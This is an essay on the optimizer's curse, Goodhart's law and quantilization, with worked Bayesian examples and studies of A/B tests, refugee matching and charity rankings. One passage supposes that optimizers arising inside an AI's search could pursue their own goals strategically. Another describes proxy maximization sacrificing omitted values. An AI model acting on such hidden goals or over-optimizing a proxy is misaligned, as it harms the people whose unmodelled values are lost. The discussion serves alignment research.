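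But the corrected maximizer has chosen a one-in-a-million option. A 3% quantilizer makes no option more than about 33 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* points out that this cap also limits the harm to whatever the proxy leaves out. Someone who wants such a limit but can't say what it should protect has a reason to quantilize even if the scores have no errors.

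### Finding the best option

An agent may know the right formula but be unable to apply it to every plan, because there are too many to list or because each posterior mean takes too long to compute.

The redundancy argument mostly holds despite the first difficulty, limited search. Suppose the agent can examine only 100 options drawn at random from the contaminated pool. If it takes the option with the highest score, it receives about 1.1 on average, because there is a sizeable chance that a bad error produced that score. If it takes the option with the highest posterior mean among the same 100, it receives about 1.8. Limited search reduces the value the corrected maximizer obtains, but it gives no reason to rank by raw score or to draw at random from the best options found.

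The second difficulty is more serious. If calculating posterior means takes too much compute, the agent has to use an approximation, which is another proxy with its own errors. A quantilizer needs only the raw scores and a way to sample from the base distribution.

Icard argues that randomizing also helps an agent with limited memory, even if working out the best course of action takes it no effort. Randomness can substitute for information the agent has no room to store. This is a sound exception to the rule that lotteries never help, but it concerns policies that unfold over time. It doesn't imply that an agent making a single choice from a list should pick at random from the top few percent.

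### When something responds to the choice

The argument treats the errors as fixed before the agent decides. This assumption fails in Icard's example of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns the player's strategy before moving. Any definite choice loses, so the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time.

For example, suppose an agent has two options that both score 1, and a saboteur can reduce the value of one of them by 2. If the saboteur learns the agent's rule first, any definite choice ends up worth −1. A coin toss avoids the sabotage half the time, so it is worth 0 on average. Even without seeing the rule, a saboteur who is good at predicting the agent's deliberations might do nearly as much damage, but could not predict the coin toss.

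This is why Demski thinks that adversarial Goodhart, where other agents exploit the proxy, seems to require randomization. Demski also concedes that a Bayesian can reason about opponents, so the point still fits within Bayesian thinking.

If the saboteur has to act without knowing the agent's choice, the agent can assign probabilities to what the saboteur will do. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the sabotage hits the first option. The first option is then worth −0.2, the second 0.2, and a coin toss between them 0, so the agent should take the second. If the saboteur does learn the agent's rule for choosing, the agent can treat each rule as an option and compare their expected values. Always taking the first option is worth −1 and tossing a coin is worth 0, so the agent would toss the coin and would still be maximizing expected value.

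That lottery is sometimes a quantilizer. If an agent is certain that it faces the adversary Taylor imagined, maximizing expected value gives the same quantilizer that Taylor derived from the worst case.

Most applications of quantilization have no such opponent, so the costs don't respond to the agent's rule, and an agent with a trustworthy distribution over the costs should use that distribution. Demski explains in the comments that an adversary is a convenient way to describe guarantees that must hold in every possible case, and that this is basically what quantilization does. Demski also suggests that an opponent could arise inside the system. If an AI searches a rich enough set of hypotheses or solutions, some of them may be optimizers with their own goals, and they could behave strategically.

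In an example from Bonassi and colleagues, the benefit of randomizing depends on who would otherwise choose. A decision-maker must judge a fact about a population from a single patient, gaining 1 for a correct judgment and losing 2 for a wrong one. The researcher who picks the patient prefers whoever is easiest to reach, and those patients are less informative. The decision-maker's expected score is 0.175 if the researcher picks freely and 0.25 if the pick is random, but it is also 0.25 if the decision-maker names a patient in advance. Randomizing therefore protects against the researcher's preferences but is no better than a fixed choice that those preferences can't influence.

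### Letting the quality of the proxy set q

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) proposes an agent between the corrected maximizer and the quantilizer. The agent has a probability distribution over possible utility functions, much like an error model, but trusts it only as far as tests justify. An agent that trusted the distribution completely would take the option with the highest expected value. Gillen's agent instead uses the test results to decide how far it can safely move from the base distribution.

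The test measures how well the model predicts true values for options drawn from the base distribution. For each option, the model's loss is −log(f / f_max), where f is the probability density the model gave the option's true value and f_max is the highest density it gave any value. The loss is never negative, and it is large when f is far below f_max. Developers could estimate the average loss from labelled examples held out of training, then add a margin for sampling error to get an upper limit B.

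Since the loss is never negative, the cost bound for quantilizers applies to it as well:

average loss under the agent's lottery ≤ B/q.

If B is 0.2, a lottery with q = 10% has an average loss of at most 2, which means the model typically assigns the true value at least 14% of its peak density. With q = 1%, the limit is 20 and the density could be as low as two billionths of the peak, so the model might be almost useless for the options the agent would choose. Gillen's agent considers every assignment of true values consistent with the limit and picks the lottery with the best guaranteed average. A better-tested model has a lower B, so the agent can optimize harder.

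If the test instead limits the average distance between proxy and true value, the best lottery is always a quantilizer, as in Taylor's work. Under Gillen's limit on the loss, the best lottery usually resembles a quantilizer, but it sometimes leaves out the very highest estimates because the model's uncertainty about them is too high. In the contamination example, the corrected maximizer likewise passed over every score well above 5.

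The limit B can be very loose, which makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be. Gillen mentions a classifier of handwritten digits with a theoretical guarantee that its error rate is at most about 16%, while the estimated rate is 1.8%. If the model is exactly right, Gillen's agent gives up value for protection it didn't need, as a quantilizer does. The limit also applies only to the base distribution used in the test, so someone still has to find a base distribution that is both safe and well covered by data.

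One commenter on the post pointed out that almost any method of restraining an optimizer is the best response to some worst-case problem. On that view, optimality alone is little reason to choose a method, and the choice depends on which worst case resembles the real problem. Another commenter worried that developers will always be tempted to allow a little more optimization. Gillen replied that a value of q derived from theory should be less tempting to adjust than one set by hand.

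## Where an error model can be learned and checked

An error model is easiest to trust where someone makes the same kind of choice many times. A large web company runs thousands of A/B tests, which are randomized experiments that show some users a changed product and others the existing one, and it launches the changes that score well. The proxy score is the measured effect of a change, the true value is its real effect, and the error is mostly sampling noise. Several features of this setting help an agent learn how far to shrink a score:

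- Many comparable past options show how widely true values vary.
- Known measurement noise lets the agent separate that variation from error. In an A/B test, the number of users and the differences among them determine the noise.
- Later outcomes, or fresh measurements of the same options, show whether the forecasts were right.
- New options resemble old ones. Statisticians call options exchangeable if, before seeing any scores, they have no reason to expect more from one than from another.

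### Estimating the prior from the scores

Ben-Haim asked where the probabilities for a Bayesian correction come from. They can come partly from the scores themselves, because a batch of scores contains information about the prior over true values. Suppose the true values have mean m and variance τ². If errors average zero, have variance σ², and are independent of the true values, the scores have mean m and variance τ² + σ². An agent that knows σ² can subtract it from the variance of the scores to estimate τ².

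Suppose ten product changes score 6, 4, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1 and −2, and each score has an error variance of 4. The scores average 1, so the estimate of m is 1. Their squared distances from 1 add up to 54, and dividing by 9 gives a variance of 6. Subtracting the error variance of 4 leaves τ² = 2, so the shrinkage factor s is 2/6, or one third. The change that scored 6 gets a posterior mean of 1 + 5/3, or about 2.7.

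This approach of estimating the prior from the data and then using it in Bayes' rule is called empirical Bayes. Ten scores are far too few for it to be reliable. With normal distributions, the 95% confidence interval for the total variance runs from about 2.8 to 20, so s could be anything from 0 to 0.8. With 1,000 scores of the same variance, the interval for s would narrow to about 0.27 to 0.39.

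The calculation also fails if the agent doesn't know the noise variance. A total variance of 6 could consist of 2 from true values and 4 from errors, which makes s 0.33, or of 5 and 1, which makes it 0.83. The agent can separate the two sources by measuring every option twice, if the two errors are independent. The covariance between the two sets of measurements then equals τ², because they share only the true values.

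Hierarchical Bayes also allows for uncertainty about the prior. The agent assigns probability distributions to m and τ², updates them with the scores, and averages over the remaining possibilities. Gelman notes in *The optimizer's curse* that Smith and Winkler's paper and his own 2007 paper use this method.

For a large batch of options, the estimated prior can describe the distribution of their true values, even if no random process generated the options. This works because, according to *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2026), a batch of fixed true values behaves in certain respects like random draws from the distribution of those same values.

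The prior's shape still matters. *Compound Selection Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which wrongly assuming a normal prior leads to the wrong rule for accepting options. The paper proposes choosing among candidate rules by how well they select, so that users don't have to fully trust the prior.

### Does picking the winner require another correction?

An estimated prior describes the whole batch of options, but the agent applies it to the highest-ranked one. In *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, Senn (2008) discusses a puzzle that A. P. Dawid raised about this in 1994. Frequentist statisticians, who judge a method by its performance over repeated samples, generally correct for selection when they use the same data to pick an option and estimate its value. Dawid argued that a Bayesian doesn't need to, because the posterior already accounts for all the data.

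Senn illustrated the point by simulating 1,000 batches of ten drug treatments. True values had a variance of 1 and errors a variance of 4, so the shrinkage factor s was 0.2. He picked a random treatment from each of 500 batches and the top scorer from each of the other 500. Each extra point of score went with an average of 0.19 extra points of true value among the random picks and 0.20 among the winners, a difference due to chance. A winner that scores 5 therefore has the same true value, on average, as a random pick that scores 5.

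This simple result requires the true values to be independent draws from a known population. Drugs developed from the same lead compound may instead be good or bad together. In another of Senn's examples, the winning drug scores 3, the others average 1, and the error variance is half the prior variance. The prior for any single drug has mean 0 and variance 1, but some of that variance may be common to the whole class. With 100 drugs, Senn's formula gives these results:

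| Share of prior variance common to the class | Posterior mean of the winner |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.00 |
| 20% | 2.21 |
| 50% | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.58 |
| 100% | 1.01 |

The other scores don't matter if the drugs have nothing in common, and the winner's lead is just noise if all the drugs are equally good. Between these extremes, the other scores raise the estimated class average from 0 to nearly 1, which raises the winner's estimate, while the similarity between drugs increases the shrinkage towards that average. An expert's beliefs about one drug in isolation would be equally consistent with every row of the table.

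An agent that ignores correlations between options can still suffer from the curse. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, calculate the bias when an agent considers only the winning score. Their main example has ten treatments, an error variance of 4, and half of the prior variance shared by all ten. Shrinking a winning score of 3.25 by itself gives 0.65, but winners with that score are worth only 0.40 on average. The bias reverses if the errors are more strongly correlated than the true values.

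Dawid's argument also fails if someone discards data before the agent sees it. Suppose a company tests one worthless change many times, each time with an error of standard deviation 1, and keeps only the scores above 1. Those scores average about 1.53. A prior centred on zero can't fix this, because its influence fades as scores accumulate, and the posterior mean approaches 1.53. Daniel Yekutieli's *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) handles such cases by dividing the likelihood of each kept score by the probability that a test would pass the cut-off. If the company instead tests many different changes once each and wants to know the value of those that pass, the ordinary posterior is correct.

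Selection also makes a wrong prior more harmful. Statisticians often express ignorance with a very wide prior, which leaves an estimate almost unchanged. Rasines and Young (2020) point out in *Bayesian Selective Inference* that under selection such a prior makes a strong assumption, namely that the true value is probably so large that selection hardly distorts its estimate.

An error model can seem adequate for ordinary options and be badly wrong about the ones it rates highest. The earlier agent assumed a variance of 4 for true values when the real variance was 1. Its forecast for an option picked at random would be right on average, but it overestimated the option it rated highest of three by an average of 0.36. The average overestimate would be 1.06 with 100 options and 1.37 with 1,000.

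### Evidence from online experiments

Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, designed a correction that depends less on getting the prior right. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, give each experiment its own prior variance, whereas ordinary empirical Bayes uses one variance for all of them. A longer version with the same title, by Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), estimates a baseline variance τ² from past experiments. With a prior mean of zero, it then sets the prior variance for an experiment with score U to

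(U² + τ²) / 4.

The table compares the two methods when τ² and the error variance are both 1.

| Score | Estimate with one prior variance | Estimate with local shrinkage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

Local shrinkage reduces small scores heavily and very large ones hardly at all. It suits a company whose experiments mostly have little effect but occasionally produce a big improvement. Estimates rise with the score in both columns, so among equally noisy experiments the choice of method changes only the forecast, not which ones rank highest.

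In simulations, the researchers tested the methods with a prior that had the wrong mean, with heavy-tailed true effects, or with experiments selected partly on a second measurement that the analysis ignored. A single prior variance worked best when the prior was right, but local shrinkage was better when it was wrong. Local shrinkage also beat the uncorrected estimates in every setting.

The researchers also analysed 167 real experiments that had paired replications. The average absolute error, in thousandths, was 1.280 for uncorrected estimates, 1.121 (12% lower) for estimates corrected with one prior variance, and 1.012 (21% lower) for those corrected with local shrinkage. Replications have sampling noise too, so even a perfect forecast would show some error.

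Absolute errors combine overestimates with underestimates, so these figures don't give the size of the average overestimate. The corrections also barely changed the coverage of the 90% uncertainty intervals, which was 92% without correction and 91% with either method.

The method assumes normal errors with known variances. If a misconfigured experiment produced an enormous measured effect, as in Cunningham's example, local shrinkage would leave it almost unchanged. Local shrinkage also uses each score twice, once to set the prior variance and once as evidence. The result is therefore only an approximate posterior mean, and the proof that a corrected maximizer avoids disappointment doesn't strictly apply to it.

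### Evidence from data-driven policies

Learning an error model is harder when the agent chooses separately for each person. A hospital or public agency might train a model to predict how different people respond to different treatments, then give each person the treatment with the best predicted outcome. There are a vast number of combinations of people and treatments, and the data may contain few examples of any one.

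In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) studied a trial of 22 text messages encouraging about 680,000 pharmacy patients to get a flu vaccine. They trained a model on 70% of the patients and kept the rest for testing. The model predicted that sending each patient the most promising message would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. The increase estimated from the test data was 3.5%, which was less than a fifth of the prediction and not statistically significant.

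The test used inverse probability weighting, which needs no model of the outcomes. It uses only the people who received the treatment the new policy would have chosen, and weights each by one over their probability of receiving it. Someone who had a 2% chance of getting that treatment counts as 50 people. The estimate is unbiased if those probabilities are right, but such large weights make it noisy.

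Bastani and colleagues then looked for a policy whose benefit the test could confirm. Their method starts from the message probabilities in the original trial and shifts them towards messages with better predictions, giving up some predicted benefit to make the test less noisy. The resulting policy also produced an increase of about 3.5%, this time statistically significant. It still chose messages partly at random for about half the patients. Like a quantilizer, the method stays close to a trusted distribution, but it does so to get reliable evidence. The error model's predictions for the new policy were still far too high.

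*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations with limited places. A refugee's chance of finding work depended on the person and on the location, but no location suited some people better than others. Rearranging the refugees therefore couldn't change the expected employment rate when every location was full.

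Each simulation trained a model on 33,000 refugees and used it to assign another 1,000. The type of model used in an influential 2018 study of refugee matching predicted an improvement in employment of around 60%, all of it spurious. Published estimates of this improvement for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. In this setup, retraining on resampled data removed most of the bias for one type of model but left large biases for the other two. Inverse probability weighting was unbiased but too noisy to be useful.

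Good average accuracy doesn't prevent this problem. In a simplified example from the paper, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, then drops to zero just before the maximum dose. If the benefit peaks at 100, at 99% of the maximum dose, a straight line fitted to evenly spread data has a typical error of only about 6. But choosing the dose with the highest predicted benefit would mean choosing the maximum, where the line predicts 99.5 and the true benefit is zero. Splitting the data would not reveal the mistake, because each part would produce nearly the same line.

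The 2018 study's researchers responded with new estimates from real data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They re-evaluated the original assignments with inverse probability weighting and with two hybrid methods, which use weighted outcomes to correct the model's predictions. The employment rate without the new assignments was 33.7%.

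| Method | Estimated gain in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 13.2 | – |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Hybrid, overall assignment rates | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Hybrid, rates among matching recommendations | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

These results don't suggest that the original forecast was far too optimistic, though two of the three intervals include zero. Bansak and colleagues also tested a Bayesian model on newer data. When the algorithm assigned refugees as they arrived, the model's forecast was lower than all the alternative estimates.

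They suggest that their models avoided the curse because of shrinkage. The original model limited how closely it could fit the data, and the newer one used posterior means, which are right on average if the prior is reasonable. Bastani and colleagues' simulations show that limiting a model's fit is not enough, since this can create predictable errors that the optimizer exploits. The real refugee data are too noisy to show how well the correction worked, so A/B tests remain the better example of a setting where an agent can learn a credible error model.

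### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Anyone who makes repeated choices can check their error model. Before each choice, they record the posterior mean and standard deviation of the option they are about to choose. Later, they measure that option's value with data that played no part in the choice. If the error model is right, the posterior means minus the measured values should average about zero.

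The comparison should include only the chosen options, since even a naive maximizer would pass a test that also counted the ones it rejected.

The number of decisions needed to detect an overestimate depends on its size. In the earlier example with 100 options per decision, the agent with too wide a prior overestimated the winners by 1.06 on average. If later measurements have an error variance of 1, the gap between forecast and measured outcome has a standard deviation of about 1.22. Over 25 decisions, the average gap has a standard error of about 0.24, so the overestimate would be obvious. It would take about 600 decisions for an average overestimate of 0.1 to reach two standard errors.

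An average gap of zero can hide mistakes that cancel out, as they did when the agent subtracted a fixed 0.60 from every winning score in the three-option example. Plotting outcomes against forecasts would expose this, because outcomes would rise by only half a point for each extra point of forecast, when they should rise by a full point under a correct error model. The agent can also check that about 90% of later measurements fall within its 90% intervals, after widening them to allow for measurement noise.

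The check can't detect good options that the agent wrongly rejects. If the prior is too pessimistic about an unfamiliar kind of project, the agent may never choose one, and its forecasts for everything else could still be perfect. Trying a few rejected options at random would provide the missing evidence, but the agent would sometimes choose a worse option as a result.

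## What happens when the error model is wrong

The redundancy argument assumed that the agent knows how its errors arise. In the contaminated pool of a million options, 1% have errors with a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1, and an agent that knows this receives 2.33 on average. Suppose instead that the agent is sure the rate of bad errors is p, but is right about everything else. It then uses the earlier formula for the odds that a score U has an ordinary error, with (1 − p)/p in place of 99/1. Its posterior mean peaks where those odds equal about U²/2 − 1, as setting the derivative to zero shows, and the agent picks an option with that score. On average, it receives the posterior mean at that score under the true rate.

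| Rate the agent believes | Score it picks | Value it expects | Value it receives on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 1% (correct) | 5.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 5.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.01% | 6.5 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001% | 7.7 | 3.7 | 0.01 |

The best quantilizer on this pool receives 1.38. A corrected maximizer that understates the rate tenfold still does better, and one that assumes a rate of about 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate, does equally well. At even lower assumed rates, the corrected maximizer does badly, and its forecast rises as its results get worse.

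Overstating the rate of bad errors loses much less value than understating it, so a designer who is unsure of the rate should guess high. An agent that thinks half the options have bad errors still receives 1.7, because it picks an option with a score of 3.3, where nearly all errors are ordinary. Above a score of 6, bad errors outnumber ordinary ones and the true posterior mean drops steeply.

### Whether data can settle the rate

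The agent could measure the true values of some options before choosing. If 1% of options have bad errors, a random sample of 100 will include none of them 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the agent would need to check about 3,000 random options and find no bad errors. To be as confident that it is below one in a million, it would need to check about three million.

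An agent that finds no bad errors in a sample can still estimate their rate well. If it started out thinking every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, then after 100 clean checks it would expect a rate of about 1%, which happens to be correct. It goes wrong if it concludes that bad errors don't exist because it hasn't found any.

Checking high scores works far better than checking at random. More than half the options that score 6 have bad errors, so the chance that ten checks there find none is less than 1 in 2,000. The scores alone can also suggest that the error model is wrong. About 9,400 of the million lie above 8 or below −8, while an agent that believes only one option in a million has a bad error expects about one score in that range. But a score is the sum of a true value and an error, so unless the agent is sure that true values never get that large, it has to check some of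 the 9,400 before attributing them to errors.

Sometimes nobody can tell from known results whether the error model is right. Those results may all come from options people have already tried, while a strong optimizer searches for plans that nobody has tried. That search may turn up kinds of error that none of the checked options had, and then even a very large clean sample is little evidence about the option the agent is about to choose.

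### Demski's objections and Armstrong's replies

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* considers agents whose whole set of hypotheses may be wrong, rather than just one number as in the table. Demski wrote it in response to Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher who had argued that an AI could avoid Goodhart's law by representing its uncertainty about what people value instead of assuming a single objective.

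#### Calibration

The proof that a corrected maximizer is not disappointed shows only that the agent can't predict its own disappointment. Someone with better information might predict it easily. Demski therefore asks for calibration, meaning that systematically raising or lowering the agent's forecasts would not improve them.

Bayesian updating does not guarantee this. The agent that is certain of a 0.01% rate forecasts 3.1 and receives 0.5 in one decision after another. It gave every other rate a probability of zero, so no number of disappointments can change its belief. A calibrated learner would lower its forecasts after enough disappointments. Demski thinks that calibration deals with regressional Goodhart better than Bayesian learning does, but calibration takes experience, and an agent has little experience of extreme values.

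#### Realizability

A Bayesian agent usually becomes calibrated if one of its hypotheses is true. Demski doubts that this condition holds in practice, because the agent is a small part of a world that is more complicated than any distribution it can explicitly use. Without a true hypothesis, its beliefs could keep swinging indefinitely as evidence comes in. When the hypotheses concern human values, there may not even be a true utility function to include.

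A theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Neth discusses, shows what can happen when every hypothesis leaves something out. Suppose resources are limited and increasing any feature of the world uses some of them. An agent that fully maximizes a proxy then reduces every feature the proxy omits to its lowest possible level, because any resources used on those features could have raised the proxy.

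Leaving a feature out of the value function isn't always harmful. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, an agent that maximizes happiness alone loses value if it starts with 3 units of each, but gains a little if it starts with 2 of each. Neth proves that the agent ends up worse off than it started if an omitted feature matters so much that every feasible state without it is worse than the present one. Uncertainty about the value function doesn't help if every candidate leaves out beauty, because their weighted average leaves it out too.

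#### Mixtures of wrong value functions

Demski first argues from intuition that averaging many roughly correct value functions produces another roughly correct one. If optimizing any one of them is dangerous, optimizing the average should be too, though the average may withstand more optimization before it fails.

Averaging helps less when the candidates share mistakes. Suppose 25 candidates each misjudge an option, and each one's error has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 0.2. If half of each error's variance is common to all the candidates, it is 0.72, and adding more candidates cannot bring it below 0.71. Candidates fitted to the same human judgements will probably share many mistakes, which favours Demski's side of the argument.

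#### Sacrificing the true value function

Even if an agent's candidate value functions include the true one, the agent may choose an option that the true one rates poorly because the others rate it highly. Suppose every candidate rates options from 0 to 1, and the true one has probability w. An option rated 0 by the true function and 1 by all the others has an expected value of 1 − w, while an option rated 1 by the true function and 0 by the others has an expected value of w. If w is below one half, the agent prefers the first option. Demski concludes that the true function is guaranteed some influence on the agent's choice only if w is above one half.

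The guarantee grows quickly as w rises above one half. If some option rates 1 on the true function, the agent's choice must have an expected value of at least w. The other candidate functions can contribute at most 1 − w to that value, so the choice rates at least (2w − 1)/w on the true function. This lower bound is 0.33 for w = 0.6 and 0.89 for w = 0.9.

This is a worst case. Demski notes that plausible candidates should overlap a great deal, since they were given weight for agreeing with human intuitions or predicting human behaviour. But uncertainty alone does not make an agent look for compromises. In one example from the discussion, an AI is equally unsure whether to make paperclips or staples. If an object that works as both takes more material than either one, the AI will make only paperclips or only staples.

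#### Armstrong's replies

Armstrong accepts that the true value function has to be among the hypotheses, and proposes to guarantee this by definition. He defines human preferences as whatever a specified process constructs from observations of people, using stated assumptions about how behaviour reveals values. If the hypotheses include every possible output of that process, they include the right one. Armstrong concedes that the set of hypotheses must be enormous. Also, if the assumptions are wrong, the process will construct the wrong values even if it works as specified.

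Another reply is that an agent doesn't have to foresee every problem if its values will let it recognize each one when it arises, as people's values often do.

Armstrong also disputes the one-half threshold, which depends on value rising roughly in proportion to resources. If losing an ingredient could cause a steep loss of value, the agent will protect it even when the probability that it matters is low. Suppose an agent divides a budget between two goods, and there is a 60% chance that only the first matters and a 40% chance that only the second does. If value is proportional to spending, the agent spends everything on the first good. If value is the logarithm of spending, which falls without limit as spending approaches zero, it divides the budget 60 to 40. A good with a 1% chance of mattering would get 1% of the budget.

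Demski agreed that some further assumption is needed but was reluctant to make it about resources, and suggested examining how closely candidates learned from the same data must agree. Demski also preferred methods that work even if no candidate is true, since people may not have an exact utility function and a large enough set of candidates may be impractical. Armstrong thought the extra information could reduce the effects of Goodhart's law, though perhaps not eliminate them. Steep losses answer the sacrifice argument for any good on the agent's list, but they can't protect a good that the list omits.

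### The regress

*AISC team report* considers an agent that tries to correct its scores using beliefs that are only approximately right. The agent would like to maximize the ideal posterior mean M, but it can compute only an estimate, M̂. It picks the option with the highest M̂, which tends to be one whose M̂ is too high, so the optimizer's curse applies again, with M̂ as the proxy and M as the target. The team calls this a second-level Goodhart's law.

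In the contaminated pool, the agent that believes in a 0.01% rate computes a posterior mean that is close to correct for almost every option. Over all million options, it differs from the correct one by about 0.001 on average. The difference is 0.002 at a score of 3 and 0.17 at a score of 5. But the agent chooses an option with a score of about 6.5, where the difference is about 2.5.

Bastani and colleagues prove a similar result for policies that analysts derive from data. Their example meets all the usual conditions for trusting a model: it predicts accurately, the treatments in the data were random, the family of models includes the truth, and analysts choose and evaluate the policy on separate samples. The forecast gain can still be arbitrarily larger than the real one. The cause is regularization, the standard practice of constraining a model's estimates to stop it fitting noise. The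 resulting bias is small for the people and treatments in the old data but can be large for the combinations a new policy selects. Including the truth in the family of models is therefore not enough if the data are limited and the regularization doesn't match a correct prior.

Analysts seldom guard against this. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from ten years of the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the reported improvement was a model's prediction, and 35 of those used the same model to optimize the decision and to predict the improvement.

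An agent could try to correct for a wrong error model by modelling its uncertainty about its own beliefs, but that adds a third level with the same problem. The AISC team suspects that extra levels don't help, since M̂ should already reflect everything the agent knows. Another level would improve the result only if the agent had computed M̂ badly.

That may be true of an ideal reasoner, but people often leave out doubts they have, and including them can help a lot. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to rates of 0.01% and 1%. When it judges a single option, it acts as if the rate were about 0.5%. It picks a score near 5.3 and receives 2.3 instead of 0.5. Even a 10% weight on the correct rate raises its result to about 1.8. Because of the regress, no level is perfectly safe, but the loss can shrink a great deal from one level to the next as long as something close to the truth gets some weight.

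### The dispute in charity evaluation

People who rank charities have argued about whether anyone can apply the correction in practice. Christian Smith, a former GiveWell research analyst, made the case against in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019). Smith grants that Bayesian correction may work very well for an organization with many past estimates and precise measurements of how those same projects turned out. Charity evaluators rarely have either, because no one has rigorously measured the effects of most programmes and many of the causes are new.

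The essay borrows David Chapman's term "wrong-way reduction" for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that needs something nobody has, in this case a well-founded prior. Smith argues that the proposed substitutes for such a prior are inadequate. Treating all possibilities as equally likely turns ignorance into a precise claim. Probabilities assigned to unfamiliar events are arbitrary. Smith imagines guessing the chance that whole-brain emulation arrives within a lifetime, and moving from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 before settling on 1 in 1,000. Under the normal formula, changes of that size in a prior could reverse almost any ranking.

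Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell proposed using intuition as the prior, but said a formal calculation is rarely reasonable. Smith finds this odd, because anyone who can describe a prior can do the calculation, and anyone who can't is using ordinary critical judgement and shouldn't call it Bayesian. Smith recommends favouring options that look good under several different models, funding programmes whose results come in soon enough to test the models, and learning more about the subject.

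The pseudonymous blogger titotal argues in *The best cause will disappoint you* that ranking options without numerical estimates doesn't remove the optimizer's curse. The curse arises whenever the ranking contains errors, as a ranking by gut feeling does. Counting how many models favour each option has the same problem, since the option with the highest count will tend to be one that the models overrate. Choices also imply a prior, even if nobody writes it down. A donor who prefers a well-tested programme with an estimate of 100 to a speculative one with an estimate of 350 is discounting the speculative estimate by more than two thirds.

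To show how the correction works, titotal simulates 30 programmes whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half are well-tested, with an error of 50 lives in their estimates, and half are speculative, with an error of 200. Ranking by the unadjusted estimates puts a speculative programme on top 93% of the time, even though the best-looking well-tested programme saves nearly twice as many lives. Multiplying the well-tested estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2 fixes this.

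Smith and titotal largely agree that the correction is hard to apply. Evaluators don't know how widely true effects vary or how large their own errors are, and the programmes with good data on both need correcting least. Errors may be correlated or heavy-tailed, and follow-up research may already have removed part of the overestimate, so a bad correction could make the estimates worse.

Suppose we vary the simulation so that the true effects of speculative programmes have a standard deviation of 400, four times that of the others. The correct factor is then 0.8 for both kinds, and the naive ranking is right. The top speculative programme would save about 621 lives. An evaluator who kept using 0.2 for speculative programmes would choose a well-tested programme half the time and save about 457 lives on average, losing about a quarter of the benefit. So the correction helps only if the evaluator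 knows at least roughly how the spread of true effects compares with the spread of errors.

According to titotal, GiveWell makes no explicit adjustment for the curse because of difficulties like these, and thinks its close scrutiny of programmes already reduces the problem. GiveWell does discount some weak evidence. For example, its estimate for deworming rests mainly on follow-ups to a single study, and GiveWell multiplies that study's result by 0.13. A further correction might count the same doubt twice. But titotal worries that GiveWell judges each programme in isolation. If one programme is still much less certain than another after equal scrutiny, it keeps an unfair advantage in the ranking.

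Gelman discussed titotal's post in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) and recalled that the 2007 paper offered the parametric bootstrap as a second remedy, besides hierarchical Bayes. An analyst fits a model to the data, simulates many datasets from it, repeats the selection in each one, and uses the average overestimate as the correction. This avoids choosing a prior by intuition but relies just as heavily on the fitted model, because if the model leaves out bad errors, the simulations will too.

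Smith's objection is therefore strong for one-off bets on unfamiliar causes, where nobody can estimate the spreads, but much weaker for a large set of similar programmes with measured results.

### How much a proxy has to contain

Marklund and colleagues formalize the shortage of information. In their model, a designer describes human preferences to a capable agent in a limited number of bits. The agent turns the description into a fixed proxy over outcomes, learns how its environment works, and then maximizes the proxy. They ask how many bits the proxy must contain for the average result to reach a safety threshold T.

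Let B be the average true value an agent would get by maximizing the best possible objective that contains no information about preferences, plus half the standard deviation of that value. Let p be the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome makes this highest. Their theorem states that

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))].

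The bracket grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose the outcomes fall into a million equal groups, and the environment makes only one group possible. The proxy then has to pick out a good outcome in every group, which takes about a million times as much information as picking out a single good outcome.

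The size of the requirement depends on the inputs. With T = 0.5 and B = 0.01, the bracket is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues reach an impractical figure for a coding agent because describing a single acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

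The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good reveals nothing about the rest. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. If some group were reachable in half of all environments, 1/p would be only 2 and the bound would drop below 5 bits. Marklund and colleagues think this is unlikely, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. The result depends mainly on whether people's values divide the world into a few broad, reachable categories or a vast number of narrow ones.

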